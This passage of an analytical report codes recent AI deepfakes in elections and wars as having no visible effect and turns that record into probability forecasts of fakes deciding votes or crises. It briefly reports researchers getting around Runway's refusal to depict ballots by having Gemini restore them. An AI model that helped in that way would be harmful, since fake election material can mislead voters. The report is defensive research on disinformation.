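Kramer testified that the call was a warning about AI. There is reason to doubt this account of his motive because he had worked for Phillips, though Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. The FCC ruled 18 days after the call that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI-generated ones. That is weak evidence that a warning worked, because the FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023.

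### Fake withdrawals and boycotts

Most of the historical election forgeries attacked a candidate's character or loyalties. Several recent ones instead gave false instructions to the candidate's own supporters. These fakes don't have to change anyone's opinion, and a few hours of confusion may be enough. But a candidate can refute a fake withdrawal simply by appearing in public.

**Buenos Aires, May 2025.** On the night before the city's legislative election, accounts supporting Argentina's president, Javier Milei, spread a fake video on X in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his party PRO's candidate and endorse Milei's, Manuel Adorni. In a second fake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, the PRO candidate, Silvia Lospennato, announced the withdrawal herself. PRO's allies complained to the city's Tribunal Electoral at 22:57, and its ruling, *Jarvis,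 Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), ordered X to remove the posts. Macri called the video "an attempt at electoral fraud", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*. Adorni won about 30% of the vote, the Peronist Leandro Santoro about 27%, and Lospennato about 16%. The fakes could have put Adorni ahead of Santoro only if they made about one in seven of Lospennato's would-be voters switch to Adorni. That is a lot for a crude video released hours before the polls opened, and PRO had been losing voters to Milei for some time. Seats were also shared in proportion to votes, so first place was largely symbolic. The code is "no visible effect".

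**Buenos Aires province, October 2025.** Before Argentina's national legislative election, a forged video showed Jorge Taiana, the leading Peronist candidate in the country's largest province, withdrawing. Chequeado (2025), an Argentine fact-checking organisation, judged it poorer in quality than another fake from the campaign, which showed Macri endorsing a rival party. A withdrawal was conceivable, because Milei's leading candidate in the province really had withdrawn three weeks before the vote. Taiana's list lost by about half a point. The historical record contains no late fake in a nearly tied race like this one. The video would have decided the result if it had kept a few tens of thousands of Taiana's voters at home, but nobody has shown that it reached nearly enough people to do so. The Peronists had won the province's own election by more than 13 points seven weeks earlier, so the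 swing against them was far larger than the fake could explain. The case is coded "no visible effect", but this is the least certain code among the election cases, and at most a seat or so was at stake.

**Ireland, October 2025.** In the days before the presidential election of 24 October, a fake news bulletin circulated on Facebook that appeared to show the left-wing independent Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. The forgers imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, rather than persuading a real news outlet to run the story. Connolly condemned the video, and Facebook removed it within hours. She won by about 63% to 29%. A fake withdrawal could hardly have changed the winner of such a one-sided race, so the case gives little indication of what the same video would do in a close one. The case is coded as "no visible effect".

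**Pakistan, February 2024.** *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* describes fake recordings, circulated before the general election, in which leaders of the opposition party PTI, including the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, appeared to call on supporters to boycott the vote. A boycott was believable because the courts had taken away the party's election symbol and its candidates had to stand as independents. PTI denied the recordings, and the candidates it backed won more seats than any other group, although their rivals formed the government. The recordings may have reduced the vote for PTI-backed candidates in some close constituencies, but the party's complaints of rigging in the count make that impossible to measure. This case is coded "no visible effect".

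### A mayor's defeat and four other fakes

Adrian Perkins, the Democratic mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, is unusual in having blamed a deepfake for his defeat in 2022. A television ad paid for by a political group put his face on the body of an actor playing a schoolboy, whom the principal scolded for failing to reduce crime and create jobs. Swenson, Merica and Burke report in *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns* that Perkins's small team decided to ignore the ad. Perkins considered it one of many reasons he lost. Another was probably a judge's ruling, reported by 710 KEEL, that disqualified him during the campaign over what he called a clerical error, although he got back on the ballot. The ad carried a label saying that it used "deep learning computer technology", and Talk Radio 960's *Louisiana Political Ad Uses Deepfake Technology and Goes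 Viral* called it an obvious parody. It is therefore not a forgery, and this report does not count it. If it were counted, it would be coded "contributory" at most, and the only evidence would be Perkins's own opinion.

**Ukraine, 2022.** On 16 March, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian television channel's website that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The head was too large for the body and the voice sounded wrong. The government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky responded with a real one the same day. There is no record of any unit surrendering because of the deepfake. Better software would have fixed the head, but soldiers take orders from their commanders and could have checked with them. The code for this case is "no visible effect".

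**London, 2023.** Shortly before Armistice Day (11 November), a fake recording spread in which the mayor, Sadiq Khan, appeared to disparage the commemorations and say that a pro-Palestinian march planned for that day mattered more. Khan later said that it had nearly caused serious disorder. Counter-protesters clashed with police near the Cenotaph, Britain's main war memorial, and officers arrested more than 100 people. But far-right activists had already called supporters to the area, and the home secretary had publicly accused the police of favouring pro-Palestinian protesters. The march went ahead, and Khan won re-election by 11 points six months later. This case is coded "no visible effect", although the recording could have added to the anger that day, as the Morey letter probably did in Denver.

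**India and Pakistan, 2025.** During the fighting in May, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine before fact-checkers exposed it, which makes it the clearest recent example of gatekeepers accepting a fake. The fake gave Indian audiences welcome news, but their government could follow the battle with radar, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire within days. There is no evidence that the fake changed a military decision, so the code is "no visible effect".

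**United States, 2026.** The best-known forgeries of the 2026 midterms are the Russian deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Democrats did well across the country, so, as with the campaign ads against James Talarico, the fakes may have lost them a few votes but not enough to be decisive, at least nationally. The code is "no visible effect".

### Genuine recordings that people took for fakes

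In the next three cases, uncertainty about whether a recording was real caused the damage or the benefit. The counts of forgeries exclude them because two involve recordings that were probably genuine, and nobody has established whether the recording in the third was.

The best-known case is from Gabon. President Ali Bongo fell ill in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia and later moved to Morocco to recover, and officials gave vague and changing accounts of his health. At New Year the government released a video address in which he looked stiff and blinked little. A political opponent suggested it was a deepfake, and the idea spread. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced they were taking power. Loyal troops ended the attempt within hours.

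Later analysis found no good evidence of manipulation in the video, and Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, reappeared in public. The soldiers' statement only partly supports the common description of the case as a coup caused by a false belief in a deepfake. Their leader said that the address had strengthened doubts about the president's ability to govern, but a genuine video of a sick man could also have done that. The Bongo family had ruled since 1967, and the president had won a disputed election in 2016. The suspicion of a fake probably added to a crisis that the government's secrecy had created. If the case were included in the counts, the suspicion would be coded as at most "contributory" to a failed coup attempt.

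In India, suspicion of AI fakes was less useful to a politician who tried to exploit it. In April 2023 opponents released recordings in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, appeared to say that members of the ruling family had amassed a fortune. He said the recordings were machine-generated. Independent analysts judged one genuine and could not determine whether the other was. Within weeks he lost the finance ministry and moved to a less important post. In the liar's dividend experiments, by contrast, denials helped politicians, mostly against written reports. But survey participants have different concerns from a chief minister deciding whether to keep a colleague.

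A Turkish case might belong in either group. On 11 May 2023, three days before the presidential election, Muharrem İnce, a minor candidate, withdrew after a smear campaign that included an alleged sex tape. İnce said the tape put his face on another man's body, but nobody has independently established whether that is true. It may have come closer than any other recent fake to removing a candidate, but İnce's support had already fallen to a few per cent, and the opposition had been pressing him to stop splitting its vote. If the tape was a deepfake, it contributed to his withdrawal. It made no visible difference to the presidency, which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won in a run-off by more than four points. A more prominent fake in the same campaign did not require AI. Erdoğan showed a rally an edited video in which a Kurdish militant commander seemed to join in the campaign song of Erdoğan's main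 rival.

### The tally of recent cases

Ten of these cases are AI forgeries, and none of the ten had a visible effect. A more generous coder might call the Šimečka and Khan recordings contributory and add İnce's tape as another contributory case, making three out of 11. Nobody has produced evidence that any of them was decisive.

| Case | Accepted by a gatekeeper | Rebuttal window | Fitted existing beliefs | Margin or deciders | Response |
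|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky video, Ukraine, 2022 | Partly, through a hack | No fixed date | No | Army and government | Answered the same day |
| Šimečka recording, Slovakia, 2023 | Partly | 2 days | Yes | 5.0 points | Fact-checked the same day |
| Khan recording, London, 2023 | No | A few days at most | Yes | No vote | Denied |
| Biden robocall, New Hampshire, 2024 | No | 2 days | Partly | 44 points | Exposed the next day |
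| Boycott recordings, Pakistan, 2024 | No | Days | Partly | Varied by seat | Denied |
| Macri video, Buenos Aires, 2025 | No | Hours | Partly | 2.8 points | Denied, and a court ordered its removal |
| Chaudhry video, India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | No fixed date | Yes | Few deciders | Fact-checked |
| Taiana video, Buenos Aires province, 2025 | No | Days | Partly | 0.5 points | Fact-checked |
| Connolly video, Ireland, 2025 | No | 2–3 days | No | 34 points | Condemned and removed |
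| Celebrity videos, US, 2026 | No | Weeks | Partly | Varied by race | Attributed to Russia |

The sixth condition, a wish for a pretext, is relevant only to the two wartime fakes, and no government seems to have wanted to use either as a pretext.

In seven of the ten cases, there were two weeks or less to rebut the fake. A short rebuttal window was the condition that best separated the historical forgeries that mattered from those that did not, but it made no visible difference in these recent cases. One reason may be that a denial now spreads as fast as the fake. Garfield's denial took six days to reach the newspapers, whereas Macri's allies were in touch with a court the same night.

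Gatekeepers accepted 18 of the 19 historical forgeries at least partly, but only three of these ten recent cases, and one of those three was a hack. The recent forgers could publish without an editor, but they also lacked the authority that the *Daily Mail* and the Foreign Office lent to the Zinoviev letter. Part of the difference comes from selection, since historians rarely record a forgery that no newspaper printed, while journalists now report on deepfakes that few people saw.

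No case combined a late release, a margin of a few points and a trusted source vouching for the fake. The Taiana case had the first two. The Chaudhry video had the third, but no vote was involved. The ten failures are therefore good evidence that a fake posted by an anonymous or partisan account in the last days of a campaign usually changes nothing. They are much weaker evidence about a fake that a national broadcaster presents as genuine on the eve of a tied election, because none of them involved one.

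## Turning the record into a forecast

None of the ten recent AI fakes had a visible effect, so adding them to the historical cases lowers the estimated success rate. Seven of the fakes targeted elections, two (the Zelensky and Chaudhry videos) targeted countries at war, and one (the Sadiq Khan recording) concerned a march.

The table uses the same method as the historical rate.

| Cases counted | Decisive | Estimate | 95% range |
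|---|---|---|---|
| Elections: historical forgeries | 0 of 10 | 5% | 0–22% |
| Adding seven recent AI fakes | 0 of 17 | 3% | 0–14% |
| Adding Storm-1516's 20 election operations | 0 of 37 | 1.3% | 0–7% |
| Diplomacy and war: historical forgeries | 1 of 9 | 15% | 1–41% |
| Adding two recent AI fakes | 1 of 11 | 13% | 1–35% |
| Adding 24 Soviet forgeries that American officials described | 1 of 35 | 4% | 0–13% |

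The last row in each group is the best starting point because it includes ordinary fakes as well as famous ones. But one network ran all 20 Storm-1516 operations, so they are not independent tests, and the true range is wider than the table shows.

The estimates also depend on how the cases are coded. Counting the two doubtful election cases (the Morey letter and the "Canuck" letter) as decisive would raise the 1.3% estimate to 6.6%.

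### What a run of failures can prove

These are rates per forgery. Voters and election officials are more likely to want to know the chance that at least one of the fakes circulating in a particular election will decide it.

Suppose every election has the same chance, *p*, that a fake changes the winner. The probability of no such case in *N* elections is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest value of *p* that fits a clean record reasonably well is the one that makes this probability 5%:

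(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no fake decided any of 60 elections, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/60, or 5%.

| Elections without a known decisive fake | *N* | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections in the seven recent cases | 7 | 43% | 35% |
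| Elections where the Alan Turing Institute saw signs of AI interference | 19 | 16% | 15% |
| Illustration | 60 | 5% | 4.9% |

The 5% limit is the highest rate consistent with the record, not the most likely one. It also applies only if the elections were comparable. A fake could hardly have changed the winner of a landslide, so we can learn little about close races from landslides. If only ten of the 60 elections were close enough for a fake to matter, the exact limit for close elections is 26%.

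The rule also assumes that people notice every decisive fake. If they notice only half, the limit becomes 3/(60 × 0.5), or 10%.

### Why more fakes need not have more effect

Prominent fakes don't have independent chances of deciding an election, because they compete with one another, and with real news, for the same voters' attention. If their chances were independent and each fake had a 1.3% chance, 50 fakes would have a 48% chance between them, and a few hundred would almost certainly change a result.

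Suppose that the last two weeks of a campaign have room for three stories that most voters hear about. If *G* genuine stories and *F* fakes have an equal chance of filling those places, the expected number of fakes among the three is:

3 × *F* / (*F* + *G*)

With 20 genuine stories, the result is:

| Fakes released | Fakes that most voters hear about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
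| 1,000 | 2.9 |

A thousand times as many fakes produce only about 20 times as many prominent ones. The numbers are invented, and they overstate the forger's success because they assume editors choose stories at random. But in the first few rows, where fakes are rare, releasing more of them does increase the number that become prominent. The effect levels off only once fakes outnumber genuine stories.

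Prominent fakes may also persuade some of the same voters, and a voter who has already abandoned a candidate can't do so again. Their novelty wears off too, as seems to have happened with the Soviet embassy's forged pilot letters in 1958.

Fakes sent privately could escape this limit. A forger who sends 10,000 voters 10,000 different voice messages, each apparently from someone they know, is not competing for news coverage. The Biden robocall used the same message for everybody, so it did not test this approach.

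### A forecast for elections

For a fake to decide an election, the race must be close, the fake must spread in time and move enough votes, and it must hurt the candidate who would otherwise have won. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions gives a forecast. The probabilities below are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
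| The margin is under about 1.2 points | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| A fake spreads widely before the vote | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| It moves about 0.6% of voters | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| It hurts the likely winner | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance in a typical national election** | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| **Chance if the race is that close** | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The 1.2 points and 0.6% come from the earlier example of a widely shared fake that makes people switch sides. Recent American presidential elections have often been that close in the deciding state, but elections in most countries are not. The chance of moving enough votes is only 25% because campaign experiments usually find little persuasion in general elections, though a late accusation can have more effect than a leaflet.

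The central forecast is therefore a one in 400 chance that a fake decides a typical national election, and a one in 40 chance for a very close one. If the world holds 50 competitive national elections a year, the chance that a fake decides at least one of them is about 12% in a given year and about 70% over ten years.

The high column looks too pessimistic as a worldwide average. With 50 national elections a year, it implies that fakes decided about five between 2023 and 2026. Nobody has shown that they decided any, so most of the five would have had to go unnoticed.

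Local elections are harder to forecast. A few dozen votes can separate the candidates, and a town may have no newspaper to check a recording. There are so many local elections that fakes will probably decide some of them, and quite likely nobody will be able to prove it.

A fake is more likely to add to a result than to decide it. Four of the 37 election fakes in the first table contributed to the result, so the same method gives an estimated rate of about 12%. These four were well-known historical cases, so the rate for an ordinary fake is probably lower.

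### A forecast for diplomatic crises

In a crisis the outcome depends on a few people, so vote margins can't be used to forecast it. Based on the record, the chance that a documented fake will decide what a government does is about 4%. Adding the Chaudhry video, which Indian news outlets reported as genuine, to the 19 accepted forgeries gives one decisive case in 20, so the estimate for a fake that officials or the press have accepted is about 7%, with a range of 0.5% to 21%.

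The forecaster should then adjust for the particular crisis. The most important question is whether anyone independent will check the fake before the government acts. If an ally supplies a recording and asks for secrecy, as the British did with the Belmonte letter, the chance should be higher than 7%. If officials can contact the supposed speaker, it should be much lower.

The forecast is different for governments that want a pretext. A fake is likely to help them justify what they already plan to do, but unlikely to change their plans. The fake made at least some difference in three of the 11 diplomatic cases, and in two of those the government already wanted to act.

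AI may change this forecast more than the one for elections. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone and persuaded an employee who knew the executive to transfer $243,000. A minister's aide could make the same mistake, and the forger would need to fool only one person.

The record also contains no case in which a forgery left a government only minutes to decide. In Bolivia, the fastest diplomatic case, the government took days. A fake recording during a missile alert would be unlike any of the cases behind the 4% and 7%, so the estimate for it should be much less certain.

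### How earlier warnings turned out

Forecasts about deepfakes are now old enough to check against events. Many predict both that fakes will circulate and that they will change political outcomes, and these two predictions have differed greatly in accuracy.

One of the few forecasts with a deadline and a clear test was a bet. In 2018 a group of researchers wagered drinks on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. No such video is known to have appeared in time, so the sceptics won. The bet was about reach, which turned out to be a poor guide to influence. In 2024 Storm-1516's fake accusation against Tim Walz got more than five million views within a day but had no visible effect on the election.

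Cavedon-Taylor reports that before the 2020 American election, the philosopher Nathan Colaner and the computer scientist Michael Quinn wrote that it was "chilling to think of the effect" deepfakes might have on it. The feared effect did not appear. False claims that the election was rigged led to an attack on the Capitol, but politicians spread them in ordinary speeches and posts.

The warnings were stronger before 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Just Security, experts expected that year's vote to be the "first AI election". They were right that fakes would imitate candidates, but there is no sign that AI decided the result. PolitiFact reported that 16 states passed laws on AI in elections and that a federal agency gave election officials a toolkit. These precautions may have prevented some harm,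 which makes it harder to judge how accurate the warnings were.

| Date | Forecast or warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A bet on a deepfake of a candidate with two million views before debunking, by the end of the year | No known case in time |
| 2020 | Deepfakes might have a "chilling" effect on the US presidential election | No visible effect |
| October 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence | Not settled |
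| January 2024 | Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years | Too broad to score |
| 2024 | Deepfakes would flood the US presidential campaign | Fakes circulated, with no visible effect on the result |
| March 2026 | 85% of Americans expected AI political content to spread misinformation about the midterms | Correct |
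| October 2026 | AI disinformation could be one of the biggest threats to the midterms | No visible effect on the results |

The Forum surveyed nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation above extreme weather and war between states. Both did far more measured harm than misinformation. But the misinformation category covers every kind of falsehood, and its effects are hard to measure, so the ranking can't be judged right or wrong the way the bet was.

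The 85% comes from a Marist University survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. It was a forecast about the spread of fakes, and such forecasts have usually been right. After the midterms, Javaid and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) both reported that AI had not appeared to sway voters. Experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper division and weaker trust, which election results can't confirm or refute.

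A forecast is easier to score if it includes a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 50% chance of a decisive deepfake in each American national election from 2020 to 2026 would score 0.25 every time, while someone who said 2% would score 0.0004.

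Four elections are too few to distinguish between low forecasts. If the chance of a decisive fake were 2% per election, there would be a 92% chance of seeing none in four elections. If it were 10%, there would be a 66% chance. The record is strong evidence against the 50% forecast but only weak evidence against the 10% one.

### What is new about AI fakes

The first argument against relying on history is that high-quality influence operations have become cheaper. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, as saying that an operation can now have a quality "that was impossible in 2016 for super, super cheap". Haugen added that operators can keep altering a post until a version gets past a platform's moderation.

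Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested how easy it has become to fake election material with AI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool they tried produced convincing fakes. One image showed a memo on official-looking letterhead about millions of ineligible voters. When the video tool Runway replaced the ballots in a requested scene with ordinary mail, the researchers uploaded the image to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

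AI makes forgeries easier to produce, but that matters only if production was what held forgers back. The KGB and whoever forged the Morey letter made their fakes without AI, and Secondary Infektion made hundreds of forgeries that almost nobody read. For most of these forgers, reaching an audience that would trust the document was harder than making it.

Private channels are a stronger argument because they weaken the evidence behind the forecast. Researchers can't see fakes sent privately, such as a voice message in a family group chat, so they don't count them. These fakes may fail as often as public ones, but nobody has the data to show it.

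The most worrying recent evidence concerns gatekeepers. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven Western journalists and write their articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation planted nearly 100 articles and posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began that year. Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران* (in Persian) reports that the articles appeared in 12 online outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Bogus Bylines" and also describes mass commenting.

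The invented reporters resemble Baron Roorback, the imaginary traveller of 1844, except that they could produce new copy on demand. They show that AI can help a forger get past an editor, which few of the ten recent fakes managed. But Ahmed describes the outlets as small to medium-sized, and their endorsement carries less weight than that of the *Daily Mail* or the Foreign Office did in 1924. Many Soviet forgeries also got into print without any known effect on policy. The operation is therefore stronger evidence that more fakes will be accepted than that each accepted fake will have a greater effect.

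Conversation is the newest technique, and past forgers had nothing like it. Chatbots shifted opinions by several points in paid trials, but few voters chose to consult them about the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler also found that people mostly ask chatbots for facts, such as the date of an election, and seldom ask whom to vote for.

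That may change quickly. In a survey described by Xinhua, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary. If chatbots become a main source of political information, whoever controls one could influence voters without forging anything. The forecast for forgeries wouldn't cover that kind of influence, which would need its own evidence.

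### What has stayed the same

Philosophers have made the most direct arguments about whether fake recordings differ in kind from earlier forgeries. In a 2020 paper on deepfakes, Regina Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because people can use them to check disputed claims, and knowing that a recording may exist discourages lying. Viewers can also learn from a video without trusting whoever filmed it. Once realistic fakes exist, they have to trust the source, which makes video more like testimony. Rini expects this to damage public knowledge, perhaps slowly.

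Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that people never relied on the camera alone. They also relied on photographers and editors to follow rules and punish those who broke them. On this account, deepfakes break rules that people had often broken before, so they make recordings less reliable gradually.

History partly supports this reply. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed ghosts, the *New York World* warned that photographs could now "lie with a most deceiving exactness". Two years later Eugène Appert used actors and pasted heads to make composite pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, and sold them widely. Photographs remained useful evidence because newspapers eventually treated faking as a professional offence.

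But that took decades, and an anonymous account has no professional reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote's argument also relied partly on the poor quality of deepfakes at the time and the skill needed to make good ones. The Brennan Center's tests have made that part outdated, but the part about rules and trust does not depend on the quality of the fakes.

Institutions can check authenticity where viewers no longer can. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends institutional backstops over digital ones. The Brennan Center's results also cast doubt on digital checks, since most chatbots failed to recognise fake images, even ones they had made themselves. Institutional checks worked in the cases of Trias's bank and the Senate committee that examined Hearst's documents.

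This approach has limits, since exposing the Niger documents did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Election officials may also lack the means to step in when it fails. Bode and Groome describe officials who see public trust as their most valuable asset but have little contact with AI companies and few resources for dealing with AI.

Weak demand for new falsehoods is another reason to expect continuity. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reviewed the 78 uses of AI in elections, argue that misinformation mostly serves people who already want to believe it. They already have plenty to choose from, so extra supply changes little. The Russian troll accounts of 2016, which mostly reached strong Republicans, fit this explanation. Fake withdrawals, such as the Taiana video, don't fit it, because the supporters they target don't want to believe them. Demand can also rise suddenly, as it did for the forged army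 manual after Aldo Moro's murder.

### Would healthier politics be more vulnerable?

Cavedon-Taylor rejects Rini's pessimism for a different reason, arguing that if deepfakes were a serious danger to elections, they should have affected some by now. The technology is already good enough to do damage, as it clearly has to women whose faces appear in fake pornography. Nor can the lack of effect on elections be explained by the fakes being imperfect, because imitated voices already fool people and even an unconvincing video can leave a bad impression.

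The proposed explanation is that politics is already full of spin, lies and careless claims. Voters distrust much of what they hear and often vote out of loyalty regardless of the evidence. One more false video therefore adds little, and a forger has little reason to make one when a crude meme would be enough.

If reforms made politicians more honest and voters more willing to believe what they saw, a deepfake would stand out as serious evidence, and forgers would have more reason to make one. Cavedon-Taylor therefore counts deepfakes as one reason against making politics more truthful, though other reasons may outweigh it. This scenario is a possibility rather than a prediction.

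The historical record partly supports this. The Zinoviev and Belmonte letters were both more persuasive because trusted sources vouched for them, so forgers can exploit trust.

Trust also helps the target of a fake, as it did when newspapers printed Garfield's denial. Cavedon-Taylor doubts that honest politicians would do much to expose fakes, because candidates can't be expected to correct every falsehood about their rivals. But the targets have the strongest reason to deny a fake, and in a more honest system more people would believe them. Voters might also become more careful about sources, believing a broadcaster they know and ignoring an unsigned clip.

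A simpler explanation for the lack of decisive fakes is that few elections are close enough for a fake to decide them, and few recent fakes had the backing of a trusted source. If that is right, trust in politicians and the media should make little difference to the damage a fake does, after allowing for the margin and for who vouched for it. If Cavedon-Taylor is right, fakes should still do more damage where that trust is higher.

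The forecast can account for arguments that AI makes fakes more dangerous while still relying on the record. If AI doubles both the chance that a fake spreads widely and the chance that it moves enough votes to change the result, the central forecast rises fourfold, to 1% for a typical national election and 10% for a very close one. One well-documented decisive fake among 38 would also raise the estimate per election forgery from 1.3% to 3.8%.
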